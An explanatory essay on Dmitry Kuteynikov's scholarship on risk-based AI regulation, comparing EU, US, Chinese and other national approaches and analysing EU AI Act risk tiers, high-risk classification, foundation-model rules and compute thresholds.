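# Dmitry Kuteynikov on risk-based legal regulation of artificial intelligence

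## Who is Dmitry Kuteynikov, and how does risk-based regulation differ from the alternatives?

Dmitry Kuteynikov is a Russian legal scholar who studies how the law should deal with artificial intelligence (AI). Much of his work concerns risk-based regulation, in which lawmakers sort AI systems by the harm they may do to people and put stricter duties on the more dangerous ones. He holds a candidate of legal sciences degree, the Russian counterpart of a PhD. In 2022 he was an associate professor of constitutional and municipal law at Kutafin Moscow State Law University. By 2023 he had moved to Tyumen State University, and by 2024 he headed its laboratory on social and legal approaches to the use of AI and robotics.

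Kuteynikov makes the argument in three papers, all written with Osman Izhaev. *Key approaches to the legal regulation of artificial intelligence* (Kuteynikov, Izhaev and colleagues, 2022) compared the European Union, the United States, China and Russia. Its other co-authors were Sergey Zenin, who directed the law institute at Tyumen, and Valerian Lebedev, a professor of constitutional law. The same four published a book that year, *Искусственный интеллект и право* ("Artificial Intelligence and Law"), on delegating decisions to AI systems, transparency and who should be responsible for harm. *Analysing Risk-Based Approach in the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Kuteynikov and Izhaev, 2023) examined the European bill while legislators were still negotiating it. *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Non-Contractual Civil Liability* (Izhaev and Kuteynikov, 2024) proposed that Russian law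 tie liability for harm to the risk level of the system that caused it.

### Sorting systems by danger

A spam filter and a program that helps a court reach its judgment are both AI, but a single set of rules would regulate either the filter too heavily or the court program too lightly. Risk-based regulation is a way to avoid both problems. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) defines it as an approach in which a regulator pursues its goals by targeting the highest-risk activities, which reduces the burden on the rest. Lawmakers then need a way to measure risk and a set of duties for each level of it.

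The best-known example is the EU AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. Gallego Capdevila and Regenhardt (2025), of the law firm Cooley, date its formal adoption to 13 June 2024 and its entry into force to 1 August 2024. In the 2023 draft Kuteynikov and Izhaev count four risk levels: prohibited, high, limited and low. (The 2022 paper counts three, with no separate limited level.)

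When comparing the European law with those of other countries, when it applies matters as much as how it sorts systems by risk. A high-risk system must meet requirements such as testing, continuous risk management and data quality checks before it can enter the European market, so the law applies before the system has hurt anyone. It also covers every field, from policing to product safety. Grading systems by risk, regulating them early and covering every field are separate choices, and a country could make any one of them without the other two.

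### The European model

Kuteynikov and colleagues value the EU model for its breadth. It regulates systems according to the threat they pose to a person's rights, so the protection does not depend on where the person encounters the system.

They think the same breadth is also a drawback, because too many requirements on the people who develop, distribute and use AI could slow the industry considerably, which would hurt citizens, at least economically. They also worry that companies may face double regulation, because the AI Act does not release anyone from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data.

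Later work supports the second worry. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews more than 40 regulatory documents and names cumulative penalties as one of four main problems, because a single decision by an AI system can break several laws at once. The maximum fine under the AI Act alone is 7% of a company's global turnover, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

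The general complaint about burden is harder to accept. The 2022 paper does not estimate the cost of compliance, and it describes low-risk systems as needing no new regulation. The burden falls on high-risk systems, so the harm to the industry depends on how many systems the law classifies as high-risk and what it requires of them, both of which are matters of drafting. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers supports the risk-based approach, which the EU says it chose to avoid over-regulation, but argues that important provisions of the Act do not follow it. The EU has since eased the law somewhat for smaller firms. According to Chambers, an amending package known as the AI Omnibus adjusts the penalty rules for small and medium-sized companies.

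Kuteynikov and colleagues treat grading by risk as a way of protecting rights, almost as if the two were the same. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* disagrees, arguing that the AI Act weakens the protection of human rights by departing from the GDPR's "rights-based" approach. Under data protection law, people can ask a company for the data it holds on them whether or not anybody has classed its software as dangerous, while a statute that grades by risk offers very little to people harmed by a system in the lowest group. The EU therefore already had a working alternative to risk-based regulation, which the 2022 comparison mentions only as a source of duplicate paperwork.

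### The American model

Kuteynikov and colleagues write that the United States regulates case by case and sector by sector. They counted 50 bills mentioning AI introduced in the 115th Congress (2017–2018) and 175 in the 116th (2019–2020). Only seven became law, and those dealt with unrelated matters such as the budget, research centres, defence and foreign relations. Kuteynikov and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate policy of letting a field develop naturally and regulating relations within it as they take shape.

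In the meantime, agencies apply existing laws. The most important agency here is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. It can use a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices against a company that sells a racially biased algorithm. It can also use the Fair Credit Reporting Act when an algorithm is used to deny someone a job, a home or a loan, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act when a biased algorithm leads to discrimination.

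The authors' most instructive example is Everalbum, a company that stored people's photographs online and could sort them by the faces in them. In July 2018 Everalbum told users that it would apply face recognition only if they agreed. The FTC alleged that the feature in fact ran by default on nearly all accounts until April 2019, and that only some users could switch it off. Everalbum had also combined facial data from its users' pictures with public datasets to build Paravision, a face-recognition service for corporate clients. Under the settlement the company had to delete three things:

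- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts;
- the facial data of everyone who had not expressly consented;
- any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

The authors are interested in the last item. They expect it to guide the whole industry, since many developers could have a model built on tainted data. They advise companies to make sure their training data is clean before they start.

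The Everalbum case supports both parts of their assessment of the American model. The advantage is that newcomers can enter the industry easily and at low cost, because they have no large regulatory system to satisfy. Everalbum shows that this need not mean weak law, since the FTC ordered the product itself deleted without any AI statute. The drawback is that a significant number of incidents may happen before agencies and courts work out how to prevent them. This happened with Everalbum too, whose software scanned faces without consent for months, which the deletion order could not undo.

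American states pass AI laws, but mostly narrow ones. When the authors wrote, more than half had laws allowing driverless vehicles on public roads in some form. Illinois required employers to tell job applicants if AI might assess their video interviews, explain how it works and get their consent first. As of December 2026, the country still has no general federal statute on AI, and the state measures that Kyrychenko and colleagues analysed come from seven states, including California, Utah and Illinois.

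### The Chinese model

Kuteynikov and colleagues begin their account of China with the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017. In it, the State Council, China's central government, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, with intermediate stages in 2020 and 2025, and promised laws and ethical norms along the way. In their view, the merit of China's approach is speed, because central direction lets the country adapt its rules quickly and bring new technology into public life more actively than the EU or the US. Their examples are driverless cars in marked zones on public roads, automated internet courts and a single social rating system.

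The drawback of China's centralised approach is state control. The authors say that China's 2016 Cybersecurity Law set requirements similar to European and American ones, but that in an authoritarian system privacy depends more on the authorities' decisions than on law upheld by independent courts. When the state adopts new rules, it keeps ample room to intervene in private companies, and it uses new technology to build a unified system of control over public life. Citing researchers at Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, the authors also note that central direction has limits, since private firms and local governments do most of the work.

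The account of China is the thinnest of the three. Driverless cars are a doubtful example of a Chinese lead, given the same paper's account of American states. More seriously, a development plan is industrial policy. It shows what a government wants to build but very little about what a company must do before releasing a product, which is the paper's focus when it discusses the EU.

China began to answer that question just as the paper came out. *Legal Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Kharitonova, 2025), a study by a legal scholar at Lomonosov Moscow State University, describes three sets of Chinese rules. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", the technology behind deepfakes, followed in November 2022, and interim measures on generative AI came into force on 15 August 2023. Companies must register certain algorithms with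 the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and disclose their main parameters. Large language models must be registered separately.

Chinese regulators proceed in small steps, by field of application. They also grade providers by risk. Under the rules on recommendation algorithms, a provider's category depends on, among other things, its capacity to sway public opinion or mobilise people, its number of users, the importance of its data and how far it interferes with users' behaviour. Services with the power to mobilise opinion must register and assess their own security. The grading therefore covers danger to public order as well as danger to the individual. Kharitonova reports that the State Council included a single AI law in its legislative plan for 2023–2024. As of late 2026, China is still preparing AI legislation.

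### Sectoral rules, principles and ethics codes

Kuteynikov and colleagues treat rules for individual fields, the usual American approach, as a serious alternative. They do so when discussing Russia's 2020 AI policy document, which lists separate tasks for health care, transport, finance and other fields. They write that universal rules are not always the sensible choice when technology changes quickly and constantly. A rule for one field can take account of how that field works and of the particular product.

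They also found many such rules inside the EU. Belgium regulated tests of automated vehicles by royal decree in 2018. Lithuania allowed cars to drive with no driver present. Denmark required its largest companies to report on their data-ethics policies or explain why they had none. The authors expected member states to revise national laws like these to fit the European Act once it was final.

Sectoral laws leave gaps between the sectors they cover. Illinois's interview law helps job applicants whom software assesses on video, but not tenants whom similar software turns away. A general statute closes such gaps, but its requirements suit some fields badly. The 2022 paper praises both the EU's breadth and sectoral tailoring. The two are compatible only if somebody decides which duties belong in the general law, and the paper leaves that open.

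Principles and ethics codes are the lightest option, and Izhaev and Kuteynikov (2024) discuss them more fully. Russia's 2021 AI Ethics Code is advisory and sets out how people and companies should behave when they create, introduce and use AI, in matters not covered by legislation. The G7 countries prepared guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers in their "Hiroshima process", and companies have their own codes, checklists and "model cards" (short documents that describe what a model is for and where it fails).

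Izhaev and Kuteynikov doubt that such tools are enough. They cite a review of technical documentation from more than 400 companies that develop generative AI, nearly all of which had only marketing materials and followed no technical standards. They also cite interviews with 27 engineers and academics in the AI industry. Many thought that carrying out their organisation's guidelines on responsible AI was not part of their job, and most believed it was somebody else's. Several independent firms often contribute to one product, so the work can go undone because everyone involved assumes that somebody else is responsible for it.

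The interviews covered only 27 people, 25 of them from North America and Europe, so they are poor evidence about Russian developers. The mechanism is still plausible, and the review of 400 companies is consistent with it. Neither finding justifies abandoning voluntary codes. The EU model leaves low-risk systems to such codes, so they are the lowest tier of risk-based regulation as well as an alternative to it.

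### How far the models overlap

The 2022 comparison presents the EU as regulating AI by risk and the US as not doing so, though its own material makes that contrast less clear. In November 2020 the White House issued guidance to federal agencies on regulating AI. Kuteynikov and colleagues list its ten principles, which include a risk-based approach, but they do not comment on that one.

A year later, in 2023, Kuteynikov and Izhaev no longer drew this sharp contrast. They wrote that the risk-based approach underlies, in one form or another, the regulatory concepts of many countries, including the US, China and Russia. For the US, they cited the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, and a Senate proposal of September 2023. For China, they cited a 2022 white paper that suggested three groups of systems by autonomy and three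 by risk to human rights. They now saw the EU as distinct because it had come closest to turning the idea into legislation.

The EU and the White House both took approaches that could be called risk-based, but they used risk differently. In the EU, a finding of high risk triggers duties. Under the White House guidance, agencies were to consider risk alongside costs and benefits. Where existing law was sufficient, or new rules would cost too much relative to the expected economic gain, agencies should refrain from regulating or turn to pilot programmes, sector guidance and voluntary standards. Only the EU would require a company to prove anything before launching a new product.

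Britain and Canada, which Izhaev and Kuteynikov added in 2024, fall between these positions. The British government declined to classify AI systems, but its "pro-innovation" approach still takes risk into account. The government planned to regulate only clearly dangerous systems and leave alone those whose risk is low or hypothetical. Lawmakers then don't have to write lists that soon go out of date, but developers have less warning of whether a product will be regulated. As of December 2026, Britain still has no dedicated AI act.

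Canada's government proposed a simpler statute than the EU's, with separate requirements for a single category, "high-impact systems". The bill was before Parliament when Izhaev and Kuteynikov wrote, but it lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

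## How does the EU model assign risk levels, and what do Kuteynikov and Izhaev criticise?

When Kuteynikov and Izhaev wrote in 2023, the draft Act had three versions, from the European Commission, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the European Parliament. They worked mostly from Parliament's text of June 2023. It defined an AI system by what the system does, regardless of the underlying technology, and Kuteynikov and Izhaev approve of this as the most flexible choice for a statute. But because the definition is so broad, the Act has to rely mainly on the risk levels to distinguish between systems.

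A system's risk level determines what its provider (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) and its deployer (whoever uses it professionally) must do. Legislators changed the draft considerably before adopting the Act in 2024. In July 2026 they amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which eased penalties for smaller firms, among other changes.

### Prohibited systems

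The draft banned some uses outright because of the danger to human rights. Kuteynikov and Izhaev list these:

- manipulating people covertly, so that they make an uninformed decision and someone suffers substantial harm;
- exploiting a vulnerability such as age or disability, with similar results;
- social scoring, where a rating of someone's conduct or personality leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting;
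- identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other bodily features;
- predicting whether a particular person will commit an offence;
- building face databases from images scraped off the internet or CCTV;
- recognising emotions in policing, border control, schools and workplaces;
- identifying people in recorded public footage without a court's permission.

The adopted Act kept most of this list but narrowed parts of it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview now lists nine prohibited practices. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, so it does not apply to police or border guards. Identifying people from recorded footage is no longer prohibited. Police still may not use real-time identification, though Chambers notes narrow exceptions that need prior authorisation. Biometric systems that are not banned count as high-risk.

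Kuteynikov and Izhaev object most to the wording of the ban on manipulation. The ban applied to systems that influence a person subliminally or manipulate deliberately, but the draft never explained what "subliminal" meant. They give the example of smart glasses that openly show pictures and videos and play music, but can also covertly read the wearer's emotions from eye movements, heartbeat, brain activity, blood pressure and skin conductivity. Because both can happen at once, it would be hard to establish that the glasses had used a subliminal technique, or that it had distorted the wearer's behaviour.

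In the example, the glasses influence the wearer only when they use the heartbeat reading to choose the next picture, which the wearer sees consciously. The draft left unclear whether an openly displayed picture becomes subliminal because the wearer doesn't know why it appeared. A regulator who could prove deliberate manipulation would not need an answer, so the gap matters mainly where software has learned by itself which pictures work and nobody intended the effect.

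Kuteynikov and Izhaev want clear criteria so that developers know the limits while they are still designing a product, and so that authorities cannot arbitrarily declare a system illegal. The adopted Act still bans subliminal techniques without defining them. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices help developers by giving explanations and examples, but they are not binding, so they protect less against arbitrary enforcement than a definition in the Act would.

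The newest ban is closer to what Kuteynikov and Izhaev asked for. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus itself, prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system built to generate such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. A developer can tell which images the ban covers and whose consent matters, though people will still argue over what counts as a "reasonable" safeguard.

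### Two routes into the high-risk group

A system can become high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of the field in which people use it.

The product route depends on a list of EU product laws (Annex II in the draft, Annex I in the adopted Act). The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one. The product must also be one that an outside body has to check against the legal requirements before sale (a conformity assessment). The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

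A system can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses in eight fields, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and access to essential services such as credit. In the Commission's original proposal, every system on this list was high-risk. Parliament added a condition that a listed system would be high-risk only if it significantly threatened life, safety or fundamental rights. Kuteynikov and Izhaev call this a major step towards liberalising the requirements on business and believe it shortened the list significantly, though they don't estimate by how much.

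The adopted Act kept the filter and made it more specific. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes having no material influence on the outcome of decisions. The exemption applies where the system is meant to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
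- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare the ground for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions.

The Omnibus has since narrowed the product route too. AI used only for convenience, user assistance, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.

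### Grading exams under Article 6

Annex III covers a program that reads students' answers in a final exam and proposes a grade for each. Point 3(b), as quoted by Limante (2026) in *AI in Education*, includes systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes". The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification give almost the same example, placing tools that propose grades for tests, quizzes and exams in scope if the results count towards a final evaluation. The product route is irrelevant because the program is not a safety component of anything.

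This provider cannot rely on the filter. The program suggests a grade before the teacher has decided on one, and a teacher with two hundred papers to mark may well accept the suggestion. The program therefore materially influences the outcome, and it meets none of the four conditions.

Similar software can stay out of the high-risk group by doing less. A program that sorts scanned exam papers by course performs a narrow procedural task. The Commission puts an admissions tool that flags duplicate applications in the same category, as long as the tool does not decide who gets in. A program that tidies the wording of comments a teacher has already written improves finished human work. One that transcribes handwriting before the teacher starts marking probably counts as preparation.

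A program that compares a teacher's finished grades with that teacher's usual pattern and flags oddities for review is harder to classify. The Act's preamble gives it as an example of an exempt system, but EU data protection law counts automated evaluation of someone's work performance as profiling, and looking for odd grading by a named teacher comes close to that. If it is profiling, the exemption no longer applies, so classification takes judgment even with four written conditions.

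The provider makes that judgment itself. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and give the reasoning to the authorities on request. The Omnibus reduced the information required for registration.

### Duties and conformity assessment

In the draft, the provider of a high-risk system had to manage risks throughout the system's life cycle, test the quality of its data, keep technical documentation up to date and make sure the system logged its own activity. The system had to be accurate, robust and secure against attack, and people had to be able to control it and, as far as possible, understand how it worked. Some systems also had to be registered and assessed for their effect on fundamental rights.

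The adopted Act keeps the core of this, and deployers carry out the rights assessment. Small and medium-sized firms could already submit simplified technical documentation, and the Omnibus extended that option to "small mid-caps", companies just above that size.

Before releasing a system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment. The draft had two kinds. In the first, called internal control, the provider checks its own system against the requirements. In the second, a "notified body", which is an outside organisation authorised by a member state, examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. Kuteynikov and Izhaev expected outside assessment to be fairly rare, happening where no suitable technical standards applied or where a provider chose it because an independent certificate might attract customers.

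They also repeat two criticisms from Jakob Mökander and co-authors, who study AI auditing: the draft did not explain in detail how to carry out an assessment, and effective checking would need an independent outside audit. Kuteynikov and Izhaev think academic guides such as capAI, which sets out the steps for a provider, can supply much of the missing detail. On auditing, they cite an audit of AI at the drug company AstraZeneca, where the main difficulties were ordinary management problems. They conclude that management specialists should help design audits, alongside lawyers, engineers and philosophers.

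Kuteynikov and Izhaev view the EU model favourably overall because they think its small high-risk group and its use of self-assessment in most cases create good conditions for business and innovation. They add that some of the most powerful AI systems and foundation models (models that developers can adapt to many tasks) may eventually need independent audits and licences before release.

Their prediction about self-assessment has been accurate for the fields in Annex III. According to the Omnibus, outside assessment in those fields currently applies only to biometric systems, so the maker of the exam grader would assess its own system. The prediction is less accurate for the product route, where the relevant product law sets the procedure. A manufacturer can avoid assessment by an outside body only if that law allows it and it has applied official standards or common specifications covering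 all the AI requirements.

Most of those standards are still in development. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The only standard published so far, on quality management, came out in October 2026. Without the others, a provider assessing itself has to decide what "robust" or "accurate" means as well as whether its system qualifies.

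Kuteynikov and Izhaev consider the filter and self-assessment separately and approve of both. Together, these let a company decide that its system is not high-risk or, if it is, that it complies. In most fields, no outsider reviews either decision before release. They propose outside audits for the most powerful systems, which is an odd choice in a scheme based on danger to rights, because a technically modest program that screens asylum applications may do more damage to a person's life than the most advanced chatbot.

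### Limited and low risk

Limited-risk systems are mainly subject to transparency duties. Under the draft, people had to know when they were dealing with AI. Providers also had to explain what the system was allowed to do, what control humans had over it, who made the final decision and how to challenge it. Emotion recognition, where lawful, required consent. Creators had to label deepfakes, except in obviously artistic or humorous work.

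Article 50 of the adopted Act contains the transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. The Act still requires deepfake labelling, with an exception for artistic work. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable format. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

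For low-risk systems, the draft encouraged developers to write voluntary codes of conduct, and the adopted Act does the same. The original Act also required every provider and deployer, even of low-risk systems, to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to support it.

Kuteynikov and Izhaev would go further and require clear rules of use that warn of possible negative consequences, with the same warnings in the interface itself. They cite research by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who found that people's prior beliefs about an AI system change how trustworthy and effective it seems to them. A company can therefore make its users less cautious with glowing advertising.

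The adopted transparency duties require less than this. A label identifying a chatbot as a machine doesn't warn users that its medical advice may be wrong. The research gives good reason to worry about advertising, but it supports the remedy less strongly, because evidence that praise raises trust doesn't establish that people read warnings or act on them.

### Do fixed lists age too quickly?

Kuteynikov and Izhaev name inflexibility as a disadvantage of the whole risk-based approach. As technology develops, legislators will have to revise the classification often.

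The adopted Act partly addresses this. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the Commission can amend the Annex III list. The Commission can also add or change conditions in the filter if there is solid evidence that listed systems are harmless, and it must delete a condition if the evidence shows that people need more protection. None of these changes requires a new law, though Parliament or the Council can block them.

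That power does not extend to the bans. When apps that "undress" people in photographs spread, the EU needed an amending regulation to prohibit them, and it adopted one less than two years after the Act entered into force. The legislators cited developments since the Act's adoption as the reason. This is good evidence for Kuteynikov and Izhaev's objection, although the EU did act within those two years.

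As a possible remedy, Kuteynikov and Izhaev point to a proposal by Claudio Novelli and co-authors for assessing risk in two steps. An assessor first develops risk scenarios, which describe how a system might cause harm, and then applies a proportionality test, judging whether a restriction is justified given what it protects and the burdens it imposes. For exam software, one scenario might be a wrong grade in a weekly quiz and another a wrong grade in a university entrance exam. The same program could then face light duties when used for quizzes and heavy ones when used for entrance exams, and nobody would have to rewrite a list when a new kind of program appeared.

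The proposal would make the law more adaptable and less predictable. A provider can quickly look up its field in Annex III, whereas two competent assessors may write different scenarios and weigh them differently. Kuteynikov and Izhaev ask for fixed criteria for prohibited systems, so that developers know what is allowed and officials cannot act arbitrarily. Both concerns also apply to high-risk systems, but the two authors do not say how much predictability they would give up for flexibility. The adopted filter is a compromise that starts with a fixed list of fields and then takes a limited look at what the system does.

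Olga Erahtina, a legal scholar in Perm, also sees a significant problem in the grounds for calling a technology high-risk. In *Approaches to Regulating Relations…* (2023), she proposes three criteria: the type of AI technology, the sphere of use, and the level of potential harm to the environment, health and other fundamental rights. The EU model already uses the sphere of use in Annex III and potential harm in the filter. However, the adopted filter omits harm to the environment, which Parliament's draft had included for critical infrastructure.

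The real difference is the type of technology, which the EU deliberately leaves out when it grades systems by use. Kuteynikov and Izhaev praise the same neutrality in the definition of AI. Adding the type of technology would probably make the lists outdated sooner, because techniques change more quickly than fields such as education or policing. The Omnibus does sort AI by technology, but it does so to specify which kinds of system each notified body is competent to assess. It has codes for expert systems, machine learning, generative AI and "agentic AI".

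### When the high-risk duties apply

Almost none of the high-risk regime is in force yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The legislators attributed the delay to missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

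The Commission's guidelines on classification are also late. Article 6 set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) only on 19 May. Consultation ran until 23 July, and in September the Commission's page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described them as a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, and the draft's opening part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

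The delay will have effects after 2027, because the duties do not apply retroactively to older systems. A company that lawfully puts its exam grader on the market in November 2027 can keep selling the same model after December without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

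## Why are risk levels not enough for foundation models and autonomous systems?

Suppose the company that sells the exam grader did not train its own AI but pays another firm for access to a large language model. Its software sends a student's answer to the model through an application programming interface (API) and gets back a proposed grade. Under the Commission's 2021 draft, the exam company would have been the provider because it put the grading program on the market. It would have had to meet all the duties of a high-risk provider, including checking the quality of training data it had never seen.

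Kuteynikov and Izhaev describe this gap in their 2023 paper. The draft put duties on whoever places a system on the market, but the most powerful foundation models were private, and their owners sold access for a fee. A paying customer cannot see the full source code, the training data or the infrastructure, which sometimes belongs to a third company. They also say the customer cannot adjust the model, which goes too far because the same passage mentions that owners sell customisation. However, a company that can tune a model still cannot check what went into it.

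The Commission wrote its text before foundation models came into wide use at the end of 2022. It used risk levels to determine how strict the duties should be, and assumed that one company knew enough about the system to carry them out.

### Adding life cycle and autonomy

Kuteynikov and Izhaev propose that duties vary by risk level, by life-cycle stage (development, deployment and use) and by the system's degree of autonomy. Dividing duties by stage addresses the API problem. In the exam example, the firm that trained the model would be responsible for the training data, the exam company for how it built the grader, and the school for how teachers use it.

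For example, their proposal would require developers to test some systems and foundation models in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting supervised by a regulator, before release. Other systems would need an outside audit, and others only an internal check. The law could also require a company to have ethical standards and a risk management framework in place first. The paper does not specify which combination of risk, stage and autonomy would require a sandbox and which would require an audit.

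The number of combinations grows quickly. An illustrative calculation, which is not in their paper, uses the risk and autonomy levels of the Chinese white paper they cite:

- 3 risk levels × 3 autonomy levels = 9 groups of systems;
- 9 groups × 3 life-cycle stages = 27 sets of duties.

A single company would face only a few of the 27 sets of rules. The exam company might face one or two, and a firm that develops, deploys and uses its own system would face three. Most of the work would fall on legislators, who would have to write all the sets, and on anyone disputing which set applies. Kuteynikov and Izhaev call their scheme more flexible, and it does give lawmakers more tools, but it also gives them more categories to revise as technology changes.

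The paper gives no method for measuring autonomy. Parliament's definition of an AI system includes the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" but gives no way to tell one level from another. A regulator could look at how long a system works before anyone checks it, or at what it can do without approval, and the two tests would rank systems differently. A program that makes a single bank transfer may do much more harm in a second than one that sorts files unsupervised all night. Autonomy can also depend on a setting, such as whether an assistant sends emails itself or drafts them for its user to approve, so the customer may choose the level of autonomy long after the developer has finished its work.

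Autonomy overlaps with risk as well. The adopted Act's filter already treats some systems that leave the decision to a person more leniently, but it applies only in the fields listed in Annex III. A program that books travel and signs contracts for its owner may fall outside all of those fields, and for it a separate autonomy scale would add something the risk levels miss.

Kuteynikov and Izhaev expected that within a few years foundation models would make possible autonomous agents that act on a person's behalf, including in legally significant ways. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that agents can now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

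### How the drafts treated foundation models

In 2023 the EU institutions disagreed about whether general-purpose technology needed its own rules. Their texts distinguished foundation models from general-purpose AI systems, which are products, such as chatbots, usually built on foundation models.

- The Commission's text applied the ordinary risk levels and added nothing for either.
- The Council's text added requirements for general-purpose AI systems.
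- Parliament's text set specific requirements for foundation models and left general-purpose AI systems to the ordinary risk levels.

Parliament's version of the AI Act did the most to address foundation models. It required their developers to reduce possible harms, use vetted datasets and keep technical documents for at least ten years after release. Developers of generative AI also had to disclose details of the copyrighted material in their training data. Kuteynikov and Izhaev cite Stanford researchers who scored leading foundation models on twelve criteria drawn from the draft and found compliance of 25% to 75%. They conclude that companies could feasibly meet most or all of the requirements.

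They prefer an approach close to Parliament's. They want specific rules for foundation models that take account of the different companies distributing them, and risk-based rules for general-purpose AI systems. The most advanced systems would face stricter rules, perhaps including audits and licences. They did not predict which text would be adopted. The adopted Act also has separate rules for models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models", and these have applied since August 2025.

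Some scholars think the model is the wrong thing to regulate. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that people can use one model to write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. The stories may be unsuitable for children, the legal documents may contain invented facts, and the code may have security holes. A rule that covers all these uses has to ignore the details that make each one dangerous and rely on technical properties such as the model's size, which are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm.

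General models are also harder to test. An exam-grading program has one task, so an evaluator can compare its marks with those of experienced teachers. A general model has no single task, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues argue that the results are often poor predictors of how the model will do at a particular job. They recommend regulating uses and impacts, and considering the whole chain of events that leads to a harm.

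Their argument is a good reason not to expect much from general safety duties on a model, but it is less persuasive against duties to share information. Even if the law regulates exam grading strictly, the exam company still needs facts about the model that only its developer has.

### Sorting the models themselves

If the law is to regulate models, it may also need to separate the powerful ones from the rest. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a blueprint from a policy organisation, proposed doing this in tiers. As Kuteynikov and Izhaev describe the scheme, it had three:

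- generative AI systems, with more than 400 providers;
- foundation models, with about 14 providers;
- frontier foundation models, the most advanced, with about 10 providers.

Requirements increased with each tier. Frontier developers would have had to undergo internal and independent external audits, stay in regular contact with the EU's AI Office (which supervises general-purpose models) and be fully transparent.

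Kuteynikov and Izhaev object that the scheme has too few groups and depends too much on current technology. The first objection is hard to assess because they never say how many groups would be enough, and their own proposal could easily produce too many. The second is stronger because "frontier" describes how a model compares with others, so a model can leave the top tier without becoming any safer.

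The adopted Act divides general-purpose models into only two classes, ordinary models and those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in the second class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros.

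The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce risks on a European scale and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The complaint that there are too few groups therefore applies even more to the Act than to The Future Society's scheme. The Act would also depend too much on current technology if the amount of computation were a poor measure of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some evidence on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and he credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress.

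The number Kaplan gives is ten times the EU threshold, so a model can be below it and still be well inside the systemic-risk class. These figures therefore do not show that any leading model falls outside the Act, but the trend could make the threshold less effective. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. If a model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train in 2024, an equally capable model would take 10^25 in 2027 and would no longer exceed the threshold.

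Other measures taken from training have similar problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They had nearly the same "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan attributes this to reinforcement learning, a later phase in which developers train a model by rewarding good results. A limit based only on pretraining loss would have treated all three models alike.

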